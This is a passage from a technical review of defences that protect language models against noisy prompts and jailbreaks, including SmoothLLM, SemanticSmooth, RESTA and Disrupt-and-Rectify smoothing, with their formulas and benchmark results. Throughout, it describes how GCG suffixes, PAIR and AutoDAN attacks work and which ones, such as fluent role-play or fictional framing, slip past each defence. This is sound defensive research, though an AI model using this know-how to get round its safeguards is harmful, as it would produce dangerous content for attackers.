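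Selection probably makes the successful defences look more effective than they are. The search kept edits that produced unusually low accuracy, so almost any further change to the wording would tend to raise it, even one that repaired nothing. Perplexity smoothing had the same advantage and still lowered accuracy, which strengthens the evidence against it.

The attack did not target the defences either. An attacker who knew about self-denoising could search for edits that survive the repair, such as a natural-sounding word that changes the task. The defended models could therefore perform worse under such an attack than these figures show. This limitation matters little for accidental typos.

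All three tasks have two labels, and both models are small and old by current standards. Wrongly repairing an instruction to write a summary or a program could do damage that a two-label task would not reveal. Larger models should repair text better, but they may also need the repairs less.

### Later tests of self-repair

No later study appears to have repeated the full comparison, though two from 2026 are relevant to self-denoising. When Zhu, Zhang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B repair whole prompts, results were better on arithmetic than on reading comprehension. The repair recovered half of the accuracy lost to keyboard errors, raising it from 65% to 73%, but none of the accuracy lost to swapped characters. Using Llama 3.3 70B for the rewriting recovered all the lost accuracy in one of four conditions and made no difference in the other three. Each condition had only 100 questions, so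 an eight-point gain is eight more correct answers.

These results suggest that self-denoising worked for Agrawal and colleagues partly because instructions are short and formulaic. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues also tried a prompt that dealt with the noise without rewriting anything, and it lowered accuracy in all four conditions.

*Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (Yang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses self-denoising for training instead. The model repairs a damaged programming request, writes several programs from the repaired version, and then trains itself to produce similar programs from the damaged version. Yang, Nguyen and colleagues object that repeated repair is slow and does not make the model itself more robust. The objection about speed applies mainly when every request is new, as in programming.

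They also found that weak models, such as a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek coder, struggle to correct a request and may add a lot of unwanted text. Their safeguard discards any repair that changes the length of the request by more than half:

| len(original) − len(repair) | / len(original) > 0.5

This is cheap and catches runaway rewriting. It would not catch a one-word change such as "sentiment" to "quality".

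### Training on noisy instructions

Another approach is to train the model on damaged instructions so that they don't need repairing later. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, did this with about 123,000 instruction-response pairs. They damaged the instructions in six ways: deleting minor words, shuffling words, deleting words at random, replacing words, inserting words and adding typos. Most of these affected a quarter of the words. They compared models trained on clean instructions with models trained entirely on damaged ones.

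The table shows accuracy on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks. In each pair, the first figure is for training on clean instructions and the second for training on damaged ones.

| Model and test | Clean prompts | Damaged prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 74.3% → 74.3% | 68.9% → 69.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 65.8% → 66.0% | 60.7% → 61.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, MMLU | 85.8% → 85.8% | 80.5% → 80.6% |
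| Llama 3.1 70B, MMLU | 78.1% → 78.6% | 71.4% → 72.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, BIG-Bench Hard | 66.8% → 66.6% | 50.6% → 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BIG-Bench Hard | 63.0% → 66.2% | 56.5% → 56.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, BIG-Bench Hard | 83.8% → 83.6% | 70.8% → 70.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BIG-Bench Hard | 81.8% → 81.7% | 70.1% → 70.8% |

Noisy training lowered accuracy on clean prompts by at most 0.2 points and sometimes raised it. On damaged prompts, most of the improvements were no bigger than the variation between repeated runs, and the largest recovered only about a fifth of the lost accuracy. Part of the reason may be that the damage sometimes removed words the question depended on. In one example, "Which sentence has the correct adjective order" became "Which has the correct adjective", and the model answered wrongly.

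Alajrami and colleagues also tested school arithmetic, but those scores are hard to trust because accuracy for Qwen 2.5 7B was about 13% when a quarter of the prompts were damaged and 45% when all were.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Self-Robust LLMs*, report much larger gains from a similar idea. They fine-tuned models on labelled classification tasks with damaged instructions, then tested them with DeepWordBug and TextFooler on five tasks, including QNLI and SST-2. DeepWordBug cut the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 72B from 84.2% to 71.9%. After fine-tuning, the model scored 84.2% on both clean and damaged instructions. Since its clean accuracy did not change, the gain came from robustness rather than extra practice at the tasks.

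CoIPO, the paper's own method, adds a second training objective that pulls the model's predictions under a damaged instruction towards those under the clean version, and pushes them away from those under an instruction for a different task. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 68.5% to 82.3%, but it also raised clean accuracy from 75.3% to 83.9%. Well over half of the gain under TextFooler therefore also appears on clean instructions and does not come from repairing damage.

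The difference between the two studies is probably due to how closely each one's training resembled its test. Yang, Li and colleagues trained on the same types of task and kinds of damage that they tested, whereas Alajrami and colleagues trained on general instructions and tested on separate benchmarks.

In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) tested this kind of transfer directly, using rewordings instead of typos. They trained four small models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others from unfamiliar task types. Two methods that add a training objective, one to align representations and the other to align predictions, mostly did no better than ordinary training on varied wordings with one wording per batch. With every method, the gap between the best and worst wording remained 40% to 57% of performance.

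The alignment methods worked as intended on the training tasks, but the effect largely disappeared on new tasks. This calls for caution about the 33.8% that Agrawal and colleagues report for representation alignment, since their training data contained both of the attacks they tested. Self-denoising without fine-tuning is less exposed to this problem and also works on closed models, whose weights users cannot change.

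## How SmoothLLM combines random character changes with a vote

SmoothLLM deliberately adds typos to a prompt, whereas self-denoising and instruction ensembling try to undo them. Robey and colleagues designed it to defend against jailbreaks that end in an optimised suffix. Such a suffix depends on an almost exact string of characters, so a few random typos can break it. The model can usually still read the harmful request before the suffix, and refuses it as it normally would.

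### The procedure

SmoothLLM needs no access to the model's weights, so it also works with closed models. It runs as follows:

1. Make N copies of the prompt.
2. Change q% of the characters in each copy at random.
3. Have the model answer every copy.
4. Have a judge mark each answer as harmful or not.
5. Take a vote. The verdict is "harmful" if more than half of the answers are harmful.
6. Return one answer, chosen at random from those that agree with the verdict.

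SmoothLLM can change the characters in three ways. The examples below are invented and use q = 10% on a prompt of 30 characters, so each example changes or adds three characters.

| Type of change | What it does | "Name three rivers in Portugal." becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Insert | Adds random characters at random places | Namxe three riv&ers in Port9ugal. |
| Swap | Replaces characters at random places | Name thrKe ri%ers in Portuga7. |
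| Patch | Replaces one run of neighbouring characters | Name three r#Q2rs in Portugal. |

In SmoothLLM, a swap means replacing a character with another, whereas in DeepWordBug it means exchanging two adjacent letters. SmoothLLM can change characters anywhere in the prompt because it cannot detect whether there is an adversarial suffix or where it starts.

A tie goes to the defence, so with ten copies, five harmless answers are enough.

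Whichever way the vote goes, SmoothLLM returns an answer to a randomly altered copy of the user's prompt instead of the original, which is why accuracy falls on prompts that contain no attack.

### How fragile the suffixes are

Most of the experiments used suffixes from GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a program that makes about 256,000 queries to a model to build one suffix. Without a defence, these suffixes drew harmful answers from Vicuna, an open chatbot built on Llama, in 98% of attempts, and from Llama 2 in about half. Robey and colleagues report that changing 10% of a suffix's characters can reduce the attack success rate to below 1%.

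SmoothLLM's results with two copies suggest that a single altered copy offers less protection than the fragility chart indicates. When N is 2, an attack succeeds only if both copies produce a harmful answer. With swaps at q = 10%, this happened in 13.9% of attempts on Vicuna, so a single copy must have let the attack through at least that often. If the copies were independent and equally likely to fail, each would have failed about 37% of the time. According to an appendix, the researchers made the fragility chart by running SmoothLLM with two to ten copies, so the chart probably includes the benefit of voting.

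Some of the recorded successes were also false positives. For GCG, the judge checked for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted any answer without one as a jailbreak. At high values of q, the model sometimes replied that the question was a series of unrelated words and symbols, which is harmless but contains none of the listed phrases. As a result, raising q to 20% sometimes increased the measured ASR when there were few copies.

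### The formula for defence success

To calculate how often SmoothLLM should work, Robey and colleagues make a simplifying assumption. They call a suffix k-unstable if the jailbreak fails whenever at least k of its characters change, and succeeds whenever fewer change. Let α be the probability that a single altered copy defeats the attack. The N copies are independent, so the probability that at least half of them defeat it is

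P(defence succeeds) = Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. This is the same calculation as for five voters in instruction ensembling, except that ties now count as wins.

| α | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 36.0% | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.4 | 64.0% | 36.7% | 24.5% |
| 0.5 | 75.0% | 62.3% | 58.8% |
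| 0.6 | 84.0% | 83.4% | 87.2% |
| 0.8 | 96.0% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

With ten copies, the defence succeeds 99.4% of the time if each copy has a 0.8 probability of defeating the attack, but only 36.7% of the time if that probability is 0.4. As with any majority vote, adding copies raises the success rate in the first case and lowers it in the second.

The value of α depends on how many of the random changes land in the suffix. Suppose the prompt has m characters, of which m_S belong to the suffix, and the program swaps M of them. The probability that exactly i of the swaps land in the suffix is

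C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M)

Adding these probabilities from i = k upwards gives α, apart from a small correction for replacements that match the original character. The SmoothLLM paper's formula has C(M, i) as its first factor, which must be a mistake, because the probabilities then don't add up to one. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) uses the correct version.

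The average GCG prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, about 96 of them in the suffix. With these lengths, ten copies and the corrected formula, the results are:

| Changes needed to break the suffix (k) | α at q = 5% | Defence succeeds | α at q = 10% | Defence succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | over 99.9% | 1.00 | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 66% | 0.99 | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 0.01 | about 0% | 0.79 | 99% |

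At q = 5% the program changes only eight characters, so an 8-unstable suffix still works unless all eight changes fall within it. The calculated protection therefore drops from almost complete at k = 2 to none at k = 8. Robey and colleagues used q = 5% when they compared SmoothLLM with other defences, and the measured ASR for suffixes was about 1%. This suggests that most real suffixes stop working after very few changes.

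### Why the guarantee depends on the assumption

SmoothLLM's guarantee covers only k-unstable attacks, whereas Cohen and colleagues' guarantee for images holds whatever method the attacker uses. A defender who receives a prompt also doesn't know k.

Fluent jailbreaks are the clearest exception, because they have no separate suffix and their effect comes from the meaning of the whole text, which survives scattered typos. If stopping the jailbreak takes more character changes than SmoothLLM makes, α is zero under the assumption and the vote provides no protection.

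Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested SmoothLLM and five other defences on six open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters, using 100 jailbreak prompts from public sources. The prompts were fluent requests built on devices such as role-play. In one case study, changing characters raised the attack success rate. They conclude that SmoothLLM's certificate gives no guarantee against fluent attacks like these, and that the defended system is then only as safe as the model inside it.

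A defender also cannot learn much about α from the votes on a single prompt. Pratap and colleagues point out that showing α exceeds one half, with the usual 95% confidence interval, requires at least six copies and near-unanimous agreement among them. With ten copies, a vote of 9–1 is enough but 8–2 is not.

### Later certificates

Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested the assumption directly on 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. They found that the ASR decays gradually as more characters change and never reaches zero. For GCG suffixes on Llama 2 with swaps, their fitted curve is

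ASR(k) ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

Six changes lower the attack success rate (ASR) to about 4%, and no number of changes lowers it below 1.3%. The ASR fell more slowly and had a higher minimum for PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), an attack in which one language model rewords a request until another complies.

They therefore replace "k-unstable" with "(k, ε)-unstable", which allows the attack to succeed with probability up to ε after k or more changes. The single-copy probability then satisfies

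α ≥ (1 − ε) · P(at least k changes land in the suffix)

Setting ε to zero gives the original assumption. In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, an organisation wants to stop 95% of GCG attacks. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the program swaps 24 characters. The fitted curve gives k = 6 for ε = 0.05. The chance that at least six swaps land in the suffix is 0.978, so α is at least 0.93. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say ten copies are typically enough, but their formula gives 99.5% with two.

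That figure looks too optimistic, probably because ε describes a single suffix, while the curve is an average over many. Suppose 5% of suffixes survive any change and the other 95% always break. The average ASR after six changes is then 5%, as the curve requires, but the defence cannot stop more than 95% of attacks, however many copies it uses. The invented cases for instruction ensembling showed the same problem with averages.

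Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, drop k altogether and work with α(q), the probability that the model refuses a single copy when q% of it has changed. They prove that a vote stops the attack with probability at least 1 − δ if

α(q) ≥ 1/2 + √( ln(1/δ) / (2N) )

For ten copies and a 95% success rate, the bound requires α to be at least 0.89. The binomial formula requires only about 0.70, so the bound is valid but loose, although Lin and colleagues call it tight.

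To work out how large q must be, they also assume that α rises by at least a fixed amount L for each unit of q. They call L a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change, whereas their argument needs a minimum rate of increase. Requiring this minimum is another way of assuming that attacks are fragile, and a fluent jailbreak for which α barely rises with q would not meet it.

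In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) certify a detector without making any assumption about fragility. The detector is simpler than SmoothLLM: it labels prompts harmful or safe after adding random character changes of the kind SmoothLLM uses. They guarantee that it will still flag a harmful prompt after an attacker has changed a given number of characters. On short harmful requests, that number averaged between 2.3 and 3.8, depending on the model. In a separate test that imitated suffix attacks, it was 5.3 for Llama 3 8B, while a typical GCG suffix is nearly 100 characters long.

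A related kind of noise, which hides each token with probability β, shows why these distances are so short. If the attacker changes d tokens, noisy copies of the old and new prompts look the same only when the noise hides all d of them, which has probability βᵈ. If the detector flags noisy copies of the original with probability p, the guarantee for the changed prompt is

probability of a flag ≥ p − (1 − βᵈ)

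With β = 0.25 and five changed tokens, βᵈ is about 0.001, so even a detector that flags every noisy copy of the original prompt is guaranteed to flag only about 0.1% of noisy copies of the changed prompt. To certify any useful distance, Chen and colleagues had to treat a prompt as harmful if the detector flagged more than about one noisy copy in 22,000. They drew a million copies per prompt to measure a rate that low. When they raised the threshold to 10% in a check on two kinds of token noise, the certified distance fell to zero.

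The limit comes partly from language itself. According to Chen and colleagues' own annotations, changing about five characters is enough, on average, to make one of these requests harmless, so a certificate that the prompt is still harmful shouldn't extend much further than that.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) also offers a certificate, but for a different defence that randomly removes parts of the prompt. None of these results gives SmoothLLM a guarantee against fluent jailbreaks, and the only certificate that needs no assumption about the attack covers just a few characters.

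### Measured protection on 2023 models

Robey and colleagues compared SmoothLLM, with ten copies and q = 5%, with other defences on JBB-Behaviors, a standard set of harmful requests. One was a perplexity filter, which rejects any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity among the plain requests, so the filter let them all through. The table gives the ASR in percent.

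| Attack and defence | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix, no defence | 58 | 2 | 34 | 1 | 23.75 |
| GCG suffix, perplexity filter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| GCG suffix, SmoothLLM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| PAIR, no defence | 82 | 4 | 76 | 50 | 53 |
| PAIR, perplexity filter | 81 | 4 | 15 | 43 | 35.75 |
| PAIR, SmoothLLM | 47 | 1 | 12 | 25 | 21.25 |

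Both defences almost eliminated the suffix attacks. The filter did so without running the model on ten copies of each prompt, so on this evidence there is little reason to use SmoothLLM against optimised suffixes alone. Small differences in these rows mean little. A second table in the same paper lists an ASR of 3 for GPT-4 with SmoothLLM, higher than with no defence.

SmoothLLM did better than the filter on PAIR, where it lowered the average ASR by 60%. Nearly half of the attempts on Vicuna and a quarter of those on GPT-4 still succeeded. The gradual decay that Kumarappan and Mehrotra measured is consistent with these results, since typos weaken a fluent jailbreak without reliably breaking it.

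The paper's main chart shows some larger reductions than the table, including a 29-fold drop for PAIR on GPT-3.5, compared with six-fold in the table. For the chart, Robey and colleagues tried several values of q and N and reported the best. A defender has to choose these settings before an attack, so the table is the better guide. The researchers presented the results as the state of the art in the 2024 preprint, while in the abstract of the 2025 journal version they claimed "improved robustness". All four models are now several generations old, so the figures are best read as a record of how the method performed at the time.

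Robey and colleagues found that attackers who knew about SmoothLLM did no better than those who did not. Chen and colleagues later measured refusal rates of only 62% to 68% against informed attackers, and they regard these rates as a loose upper bound on SmoothLLM's true robustness.

### Clean accuracy in the original experiments

Robey and colleagues ran SmoothLLM on three question sets to measure how much it reduces accuracy on harmless prompts. PIQA tests physical common sense with two options per question. OpenBookQA has elementary science questions with four options. ToxiGen asks whether a statement is toxic. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 2 with patch changes.

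| Test | Guessing | No defence | q = 2%, N = 2 | q = 2%, N = 20 | q = 5%, N = 2 | q = 5%, N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 50% | 76.7% | 66.2% | 72.6% | 58.0% | 70.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 25% | 33.8% | 32.6% | 31.6% | 28.6% | 25.6% |
| ToxiGen | 50% | 51.6% | 49.3% | 50.5% | 49.8% | 49.3% |

At q = 5% and N = 20, Llama 2 lost 6.4 points on PIQA and 8.2 on OpenBookQA. Its OpenBookQA score fell from 8.8 points above random guessing to 0.6 points above, so it lost over 90% of its advantage over guessing, compared with about a quarter on PIQA. Vicuna's scores fell similarly, from 33.1% to 25.8% on OpenBookQA and from 77.4% to 71.9% on PIQA. Robey and colleagues describe the scores with and without the defence as "particularly close" on OpenBookQA and ToxiGen. For OpenBookQA, this is reasonable at q = 2%, where the loss was about two points, but not at q = 5%.

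The ToxiGen scores are close because both models were barely better than chance even without a defence. Llama 2 scored 51.6% and Vicuna 52.9%, where guessing would give about 50%. A defence that reduced both models to guessing would lower their scores by only two or three points, so ToxiGen provides no evidence that SmoothLLM preserves accuracy.

On PIQA, the only one of the three tests where the models started well above guessing, the loss was clear at every setting. Robey and colleagues also ran SmoothLLM on a test of whether a model obeys specific requirements in a prompt. Performance fell roughly linearly as q rose, a trade-off they call "non-negligible".

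### How q and N move the cost

Raising q makes it more likely that enough changes land in a suffix to break it, but also makes harmless prompts harder to read. For Llama 2 on PIQA with ten copies and patches, accuracy fell from 70.5% at q = 2% to 67.0% at q = 5%. In the earlier calculation, a suffix that takes eight changes to break almost always survives at q = 5% but almost never at q = 10%.

The type of change matters as much. A patch alters one place and leaves the rest of the prompt intact, so it lowers accuracy less but is more likely to miss what makes the attack work. With two copies and q = 10%, GCG's ASR on Vicuna was 39.8% with patches and 13.9% with swaps. But at q = 5% and N = 20, swaps lowered Llama 2's PIQA accuracy by 12.4 points to 64.3%, about twice the loss with patches. The paper's claim that the ASR falls below 1% for both models with more than six copies refers to swaps,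 so combining that figure with the patch accuracies would overrate the defence.

Increasing the number of copies from two to twenty raised PIQA accuracy from 58.0% to 70.3%. This is puzzling because the procedure returns one randomly chosen answer. On a harmless question, the judge normally gives all the copies the same mark, so the number of copies should not affect the accuracy of the returned answer. Robey and colleagues attribute the gain to a better estimate of the majority vote, which suggests that they took the vote over the answer options on these tests.

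If the vote was taken over the answer options, the figures for N = 20 overstate SmoothLLM's performance as a chatbot, where no such vote is possible. The figures for N = 2 are a better guide, since two votes can only agree or tie. On PIQA, they show a loss of nearly 19 points with patches at q = 5%. A vote over options would also explain why extra copies did not help on OpenBookQA, where the models were usually wrong.

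Every extra copy also requires another model call and another check by the judge. The delay grows much more slowly than the number of calls, because the copies can run at the same time. On one graphics processor, going from two copies to ten raised Vicuna's time per prompt from about 3.5 to 4.2 seconds. Robey and colleagues argue that SmoothLLM is efficient because GCG needs at least ten thousand times as many queries. But an attacker builds a suffix once, whereas the defender must generate N answers to every prompt, including harmless ones. Later independent measurements found a substantial loss of accuracy and a substantial increase in computation.

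### The tilted vote

Robey and colleagues also describe a variant that avoids the loss of clean accuracy. It raises the threshold for a "harmful" verdict from one half to (N − 1)/N, so with ten copies all ten answers must be harmful. If the vote finds no jailbreak, the model answers the original prompt.

On a harmless prompt, the damaged copies are then used only to test the prompt. None of them should produce a harmful answer, so the user gets the same answer as without the defence, though this requires one more model call. On the test of specific requirements, performance matched the undefended model's at every value of q.

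As described, though, the rule would not stop jailbreaks. If a suffix works on the intact prompt but fails in every altered copy, the vote finds no jailbreak, so the model answers the intact prompt and gives the harmful answer. If all ten copies produce harmful answers instead, the program returns one of those. A jailbreak that works on the undefended model would therefore succeed either way, and Vicuna's ASR for GCG should stay near 58%. The paper reports 0% for GCG and, for PAIR, 43%, slightly below the 47% of ordinary SmoothLLM. The experiments must have used a different rule from the printed one.

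Lin and colleagues' judge checks whether the model accepted or refused each copy, rather than whether the answer was harmful. If the model accepted more than half, the user gets an answer to the original question. Otherwise, the program returns one of the refusals. This rule can block a prompt with a fragile suffix, because its copies lead to refusals, while still giving an ordinary question a clean answer.

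This version can still refuse harmless questions. If the typos confuse the model so much that it declines most copies of one, the user gets a refusal instead of what might only have been a worse answer, so some of the lost accuracy becomes over-refusal. The rule also doesn't protect against a fluent jailbreak that survives in most copies.

The other way to protect clean accuracy is to alter the copies without garbling them. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, by Ji, Hou and colleagues, describes an attempt to do this by replacing random typos with changes such as paraphrases. All four SmoothLLM researchers also worked on that paper.

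## Smoothing methods that try to preserve meaning

Five later defences also alter copies of a prompt and combine the results, but they are designed to avoid SmoothLLM's loss of accuracy by disrupting jailbreaks while keeping ordinary requests as readable as before. Three reword or repair the copies, one adds noise inside the model, and one hides words and trains the model to handle the gaps.

### SemanticSmooth

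In SemanticSmooth, Ji and colleagues have the model itself reword ten copies of the prompt. It can correct the spelling, put the verbs in the past tense, swap in synonyms, translate into French, summarise, paraphrase, or format the text with headings and bullet points. The vote works as in SmoothLLM, except that the judge checks whether the model answered or refused.

The rewordings can be chosen at random, or a small trained network can choose them for each prompt. Training maximises

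E[ −J ] over jailbreaks + E[ C ] over harmless prompts

where J is 1 if the model answers and −1 if it refuses, and C is 1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise. The trained network mostly picks summaries and new layouts for jailbreaks, and spelling and tense changes for ordinary prompts.

The table shows results for Vicuna 13B on 50 harmful requests. AutoDAN is an attack that starts from handwritten jailbreaks and refines them automatically. IFEval has 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as writing only in lower case. AlpacaEval gives the share of answers that a judge model prefers to a reference answer. The three attack columns give the ASR, and all figures are percentages.

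| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 46.8 | 86.9 |
| SmoothLLM, swaps | 0 | 46 | 56 | 18.7 | 58.7 |
| Spelling correction only | 14 | 52 | 50 | 42.9 | 81.9 |
| Summary only | 4 | 28 | 28 | 29.1 | 63.1 |
| SemanticSmooth, random choice | 8 | 44 | 44 | 30.7 | 68.2 |
| SemanticSmooth, learned choice | 2 | 20 | 26 | 44.2 | 84.4 |

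With the learned choice, Vicuna lost 2.6 points on IFEval, compared with 28.1 under SmoothLLM, and far fewer fluent attacks succeeded. But Llama 2 lost 13.6 points, falling from 44.7% to 31.1%.

Those attacks targeted the undefended model. When the attacks targeted the defended Vicuna, PAIR succeeded 34% of the time and AutoDAN 42%. Ji and colleagues called the method's robustness "state-of-the-art" in their 2024 preprint and "strong" in the abstract of the version published in December 2025.

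### Attacks that survive rewording

A rewording that preserves a prompt's meaning also preserves any harmful request in it. In one published example, a GCG prompt contains a request for a password-cracking algorithm, followed by gibberish. All three rewordings shown keep the request, and the summary turns the gibberish into a wish for humour and "quip formats". In another, a PAIR prompt sets mail fraud in a story where crime is legal, and the summary still includes a request for the fraud as part of a story.

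Ji and colleagues checked 100 paraphrased GCG prompts by hand. The suffix disappeared in 17 and became a readable instruction in the other 83, often to write the answer as a poem or as program code, which are familiar jailbreak tricks. They also showed people a reply to one GCG prompt, along with two paraphrased prompts, and asked which prompt had produced it. People chose correctly 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the paraphrases probably capture some of what the gibberish suffix means to the model.

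Only 12% of GCG attacks on Vicuna succeeded when every copy of the prompt was a paraphrase. As with SmoothLLM, the defence works because the model itself refuses the request once the attacker's exact wording is gone.

PAIR disguises a request through what the prompt says, for example by placing it in a fictional setting, and a good paraphrase keeps that setting. Paraphrasing alone let through 40% of PAIR attacks on Vicuna, while summarising, which drops details, let through 28%. Some of the protection against fluent attacks therefore seems to come from losing part of the prompt's meaning.

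### Filling in masked words

*Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes SelfDenoise, a method that hides random words in each copy of the input and asks the model to fill the blanks with words that fit. The model then does the task on every completed copy, and a vote decides the result. SelfDenoise differs from the single repair of a damaged instruction described earlier because it creates the damage itself and, in the classification tests, works on the data sample.

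When the program hides more than about 60% of the words, it deletes the blanks instead of filling them. According to the paper, the words the model fills in at such high rates can change the sentence's meaning.

The classification tests ran Alpaca on 200 film reviews (SST-2) and 200 news articles (AG News). DeepWordBug attacked the samples while the defence was running.

| Defence | SST-2, clean | SST-2, attacked | AG News, clean | AG News, attacked |
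|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 52.0% | 85.0% | 58.5% |
| Hidden words left blank | 84.0% | 52.5% | 82.0% | 58.0% |
| Hidden words filled in | 90.0% | 64.5% | 84.0% | 70.0% |

Filling the blanks restored the clean accuracy lost by hiding words, and the remaining differences of one point amount to two samples. But the program hid only 5% of the words in these tests. Against jailbreaks, SelfDenoise usually did best with 30% hidden, and the paper gives no score on harmless tasks for that setting, so it is unclear how much accuracy the stronger defence loses.

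The jailbreak scores also depend on an unusual counting rule. The researchers counted a defence as successful only if the model recognised the request as harmful and refused it. If the model replied that it could not understand the question, that counted as a failure. With 30% of characters changed, SmoothLLM scored only 24% against GCG, because the other 76% of replies expressed confusion.

The rule is reasonable for judging whether a prompt is still readable, but it understates SmoothLLM's protection. When PAIR targeted the defended model at 30% noise, the model refused 68% of requests with SelfDenoise. With SmoothLLM, it refused 50% and failed to understand another 18%, so the two defences let through the same share of harmful answers.

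### Noise on internal word representations

The defence in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) leaves the text alone. Before a model processes a token, it turns the token into an embedding, a list of numbers that partly represents its meaning. The defence, RESTA, makes ten copies of the embeddings for the user's text and adds random noise to each. In one version, the noise acts only along the embedding's own direction:

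e′ = e + z · e/‖e‖

where e is the embedding, ‖e‖ its length and z a random number with standard deviation σ. Hase and colleagues chose this version because direction may carry much of a word's meaning.

The ten copies vote on each token. The most common choice is added to the answer, and all the copies continue from there. After 20 tokens, the model finishes the answer from the original prompt without noise. The reasoning is that an answer that starts with a refusal usually continues as one. Voting on tokens also avoids having to combine whole paragraphs, but the method requires access to the model's embeddings, which customers of closed models do not have.

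The table shows results, in percentages, for Vicuna 13B with noise added along the embedding's direction. The AlpacaEval scores here are based on a different reference model, so they cannot be compared with those for SemanticSmooth.

| Defence | ASR, GCG | ASR, PAIR | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 84.1 | 61.5 | 47.0 |
| SmoothLLM | 7 | 65.8 | 27.8 | 24.0 |
| RESTA, σ = 0.4 | – | 50.0 | 60.5 | 44.4 |
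| RESTA, σ = 0.8 | 9 | – | 57.7 | 31.4 |
| RESTA, σ = 1.0 | 2 | 30.4 | 50.3 | 27.5 |

RESTA clearly beats SmoothLLM here, but the trade-off remains. At σ = 0.8, Vicuna lost only 6% of its AlpacaEval score but a third of its IFEval score. Noise at the start of an answer can probably make it break a strict requirement, such as avoiding capital letters, even when the answer still gets a good rating from a judge. Measuring only general answer quality would have missed most of the loss.

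Hase and colleagues also tested a version that changed characters but kept the vote on tokens. Against GCG, it had the same IFEval score as RESTA at σ = 0.8 but let through 44% of attacks instead of 9%, so the noise on embeddings does matter. On Llama 2, however, changing 2% of characters stopped every attack in the one set they tried, as RESTA did. The best type of noise also varied with the attack and the model, and a defender would have to choose it in advance.

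### Damaging a prompt and then repairing it

Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing (Lin and colleagues, May 2026) combines SmoothLLM with SemanticSmooth. It first randomly changes characters or words in each copy of the prompt, then repairs the copy with one of SemanticSmooth's seven rewordings so that the model receives normal text.

Lin and colleagues argue that the repair rarely cancels out the damage by restoring the original prompt, because the damage affects a few words while the repair rewords the whole text. They mix character and word changes because each suits a different attack. In a test at a 10% damage rate, GCG had an ASR of 3% to 10% against character changes and 17% to 26% against word changes. Word changes did better against PAIR, with an ASR of 50% to 60% compared with 72% to 78% for character changes.

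The table extends the earlier comparison of their theorem with the binomial formula to other numbers of copies. It shows the refusal rate α that a single altered copy needs for the vote to stop an attack 95% of the time.

| Copies | α required by the theorem | α actually needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | more than 1 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

With more copies, the required α falls towards one half but never below it. The theorem gives no guarantee for two copies, since α cannot exceed 1. Lin and colleagues still found that two copies cut GCG's success on Llama 2 from 49.4% to 1% or less. Using two copies took 1.6 seconds, compared with 0.7 seconds for one and 7.7 for ten.

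The theorem assumes a value for α and does not prove that repair raises it. Lin and colleagues argue that repair does raise α, because it changes the prompt further and so less initial damage is needed to break the attack. But in their plot of prompt embeddings, prompts moved less when the defence succeeded than when it failed, so the amount of change does not seem to be what stops an attack.

The next table shows their results as percentages, averaged over Vicuna, Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-3.5. The AutoDAN-Turbo attack combines several jailbreak strategies.

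| Defence | ASR, PAIR | ASR, AutoDAN-Turbo | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 58.8 | 49.9 |
| SmoothLLM | 29.0 | 46.3 | 28.0 |
| SemanticSmooth, learned choice | 16.0 | 33.5 | 45.3 |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify, random choice | 20.0 | 39.5 | 42.0 |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify, learned choice | 11.0 | 27.0 | 47.4 |

The learned version has the best balance in the table. It lost an average of 2.5 points on IFEval, about a ninth of SmoothLLM's loss. AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded in 38% of attempts on Vicuna and on Qwen 2.5.

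It is unclear what kind of loss the IFEval scores measure. Since this method answers the original prompt when the vote finds no jailbreak, accuracy on harmless prompts should fall only when the defence refuses them. Vicuna's drop from 38.1% to 30.5% with random choice would then mean that the defence refused about a fifth of the instructions Vicuna would otherwise have followed, which is a high rate for ordinary requests.

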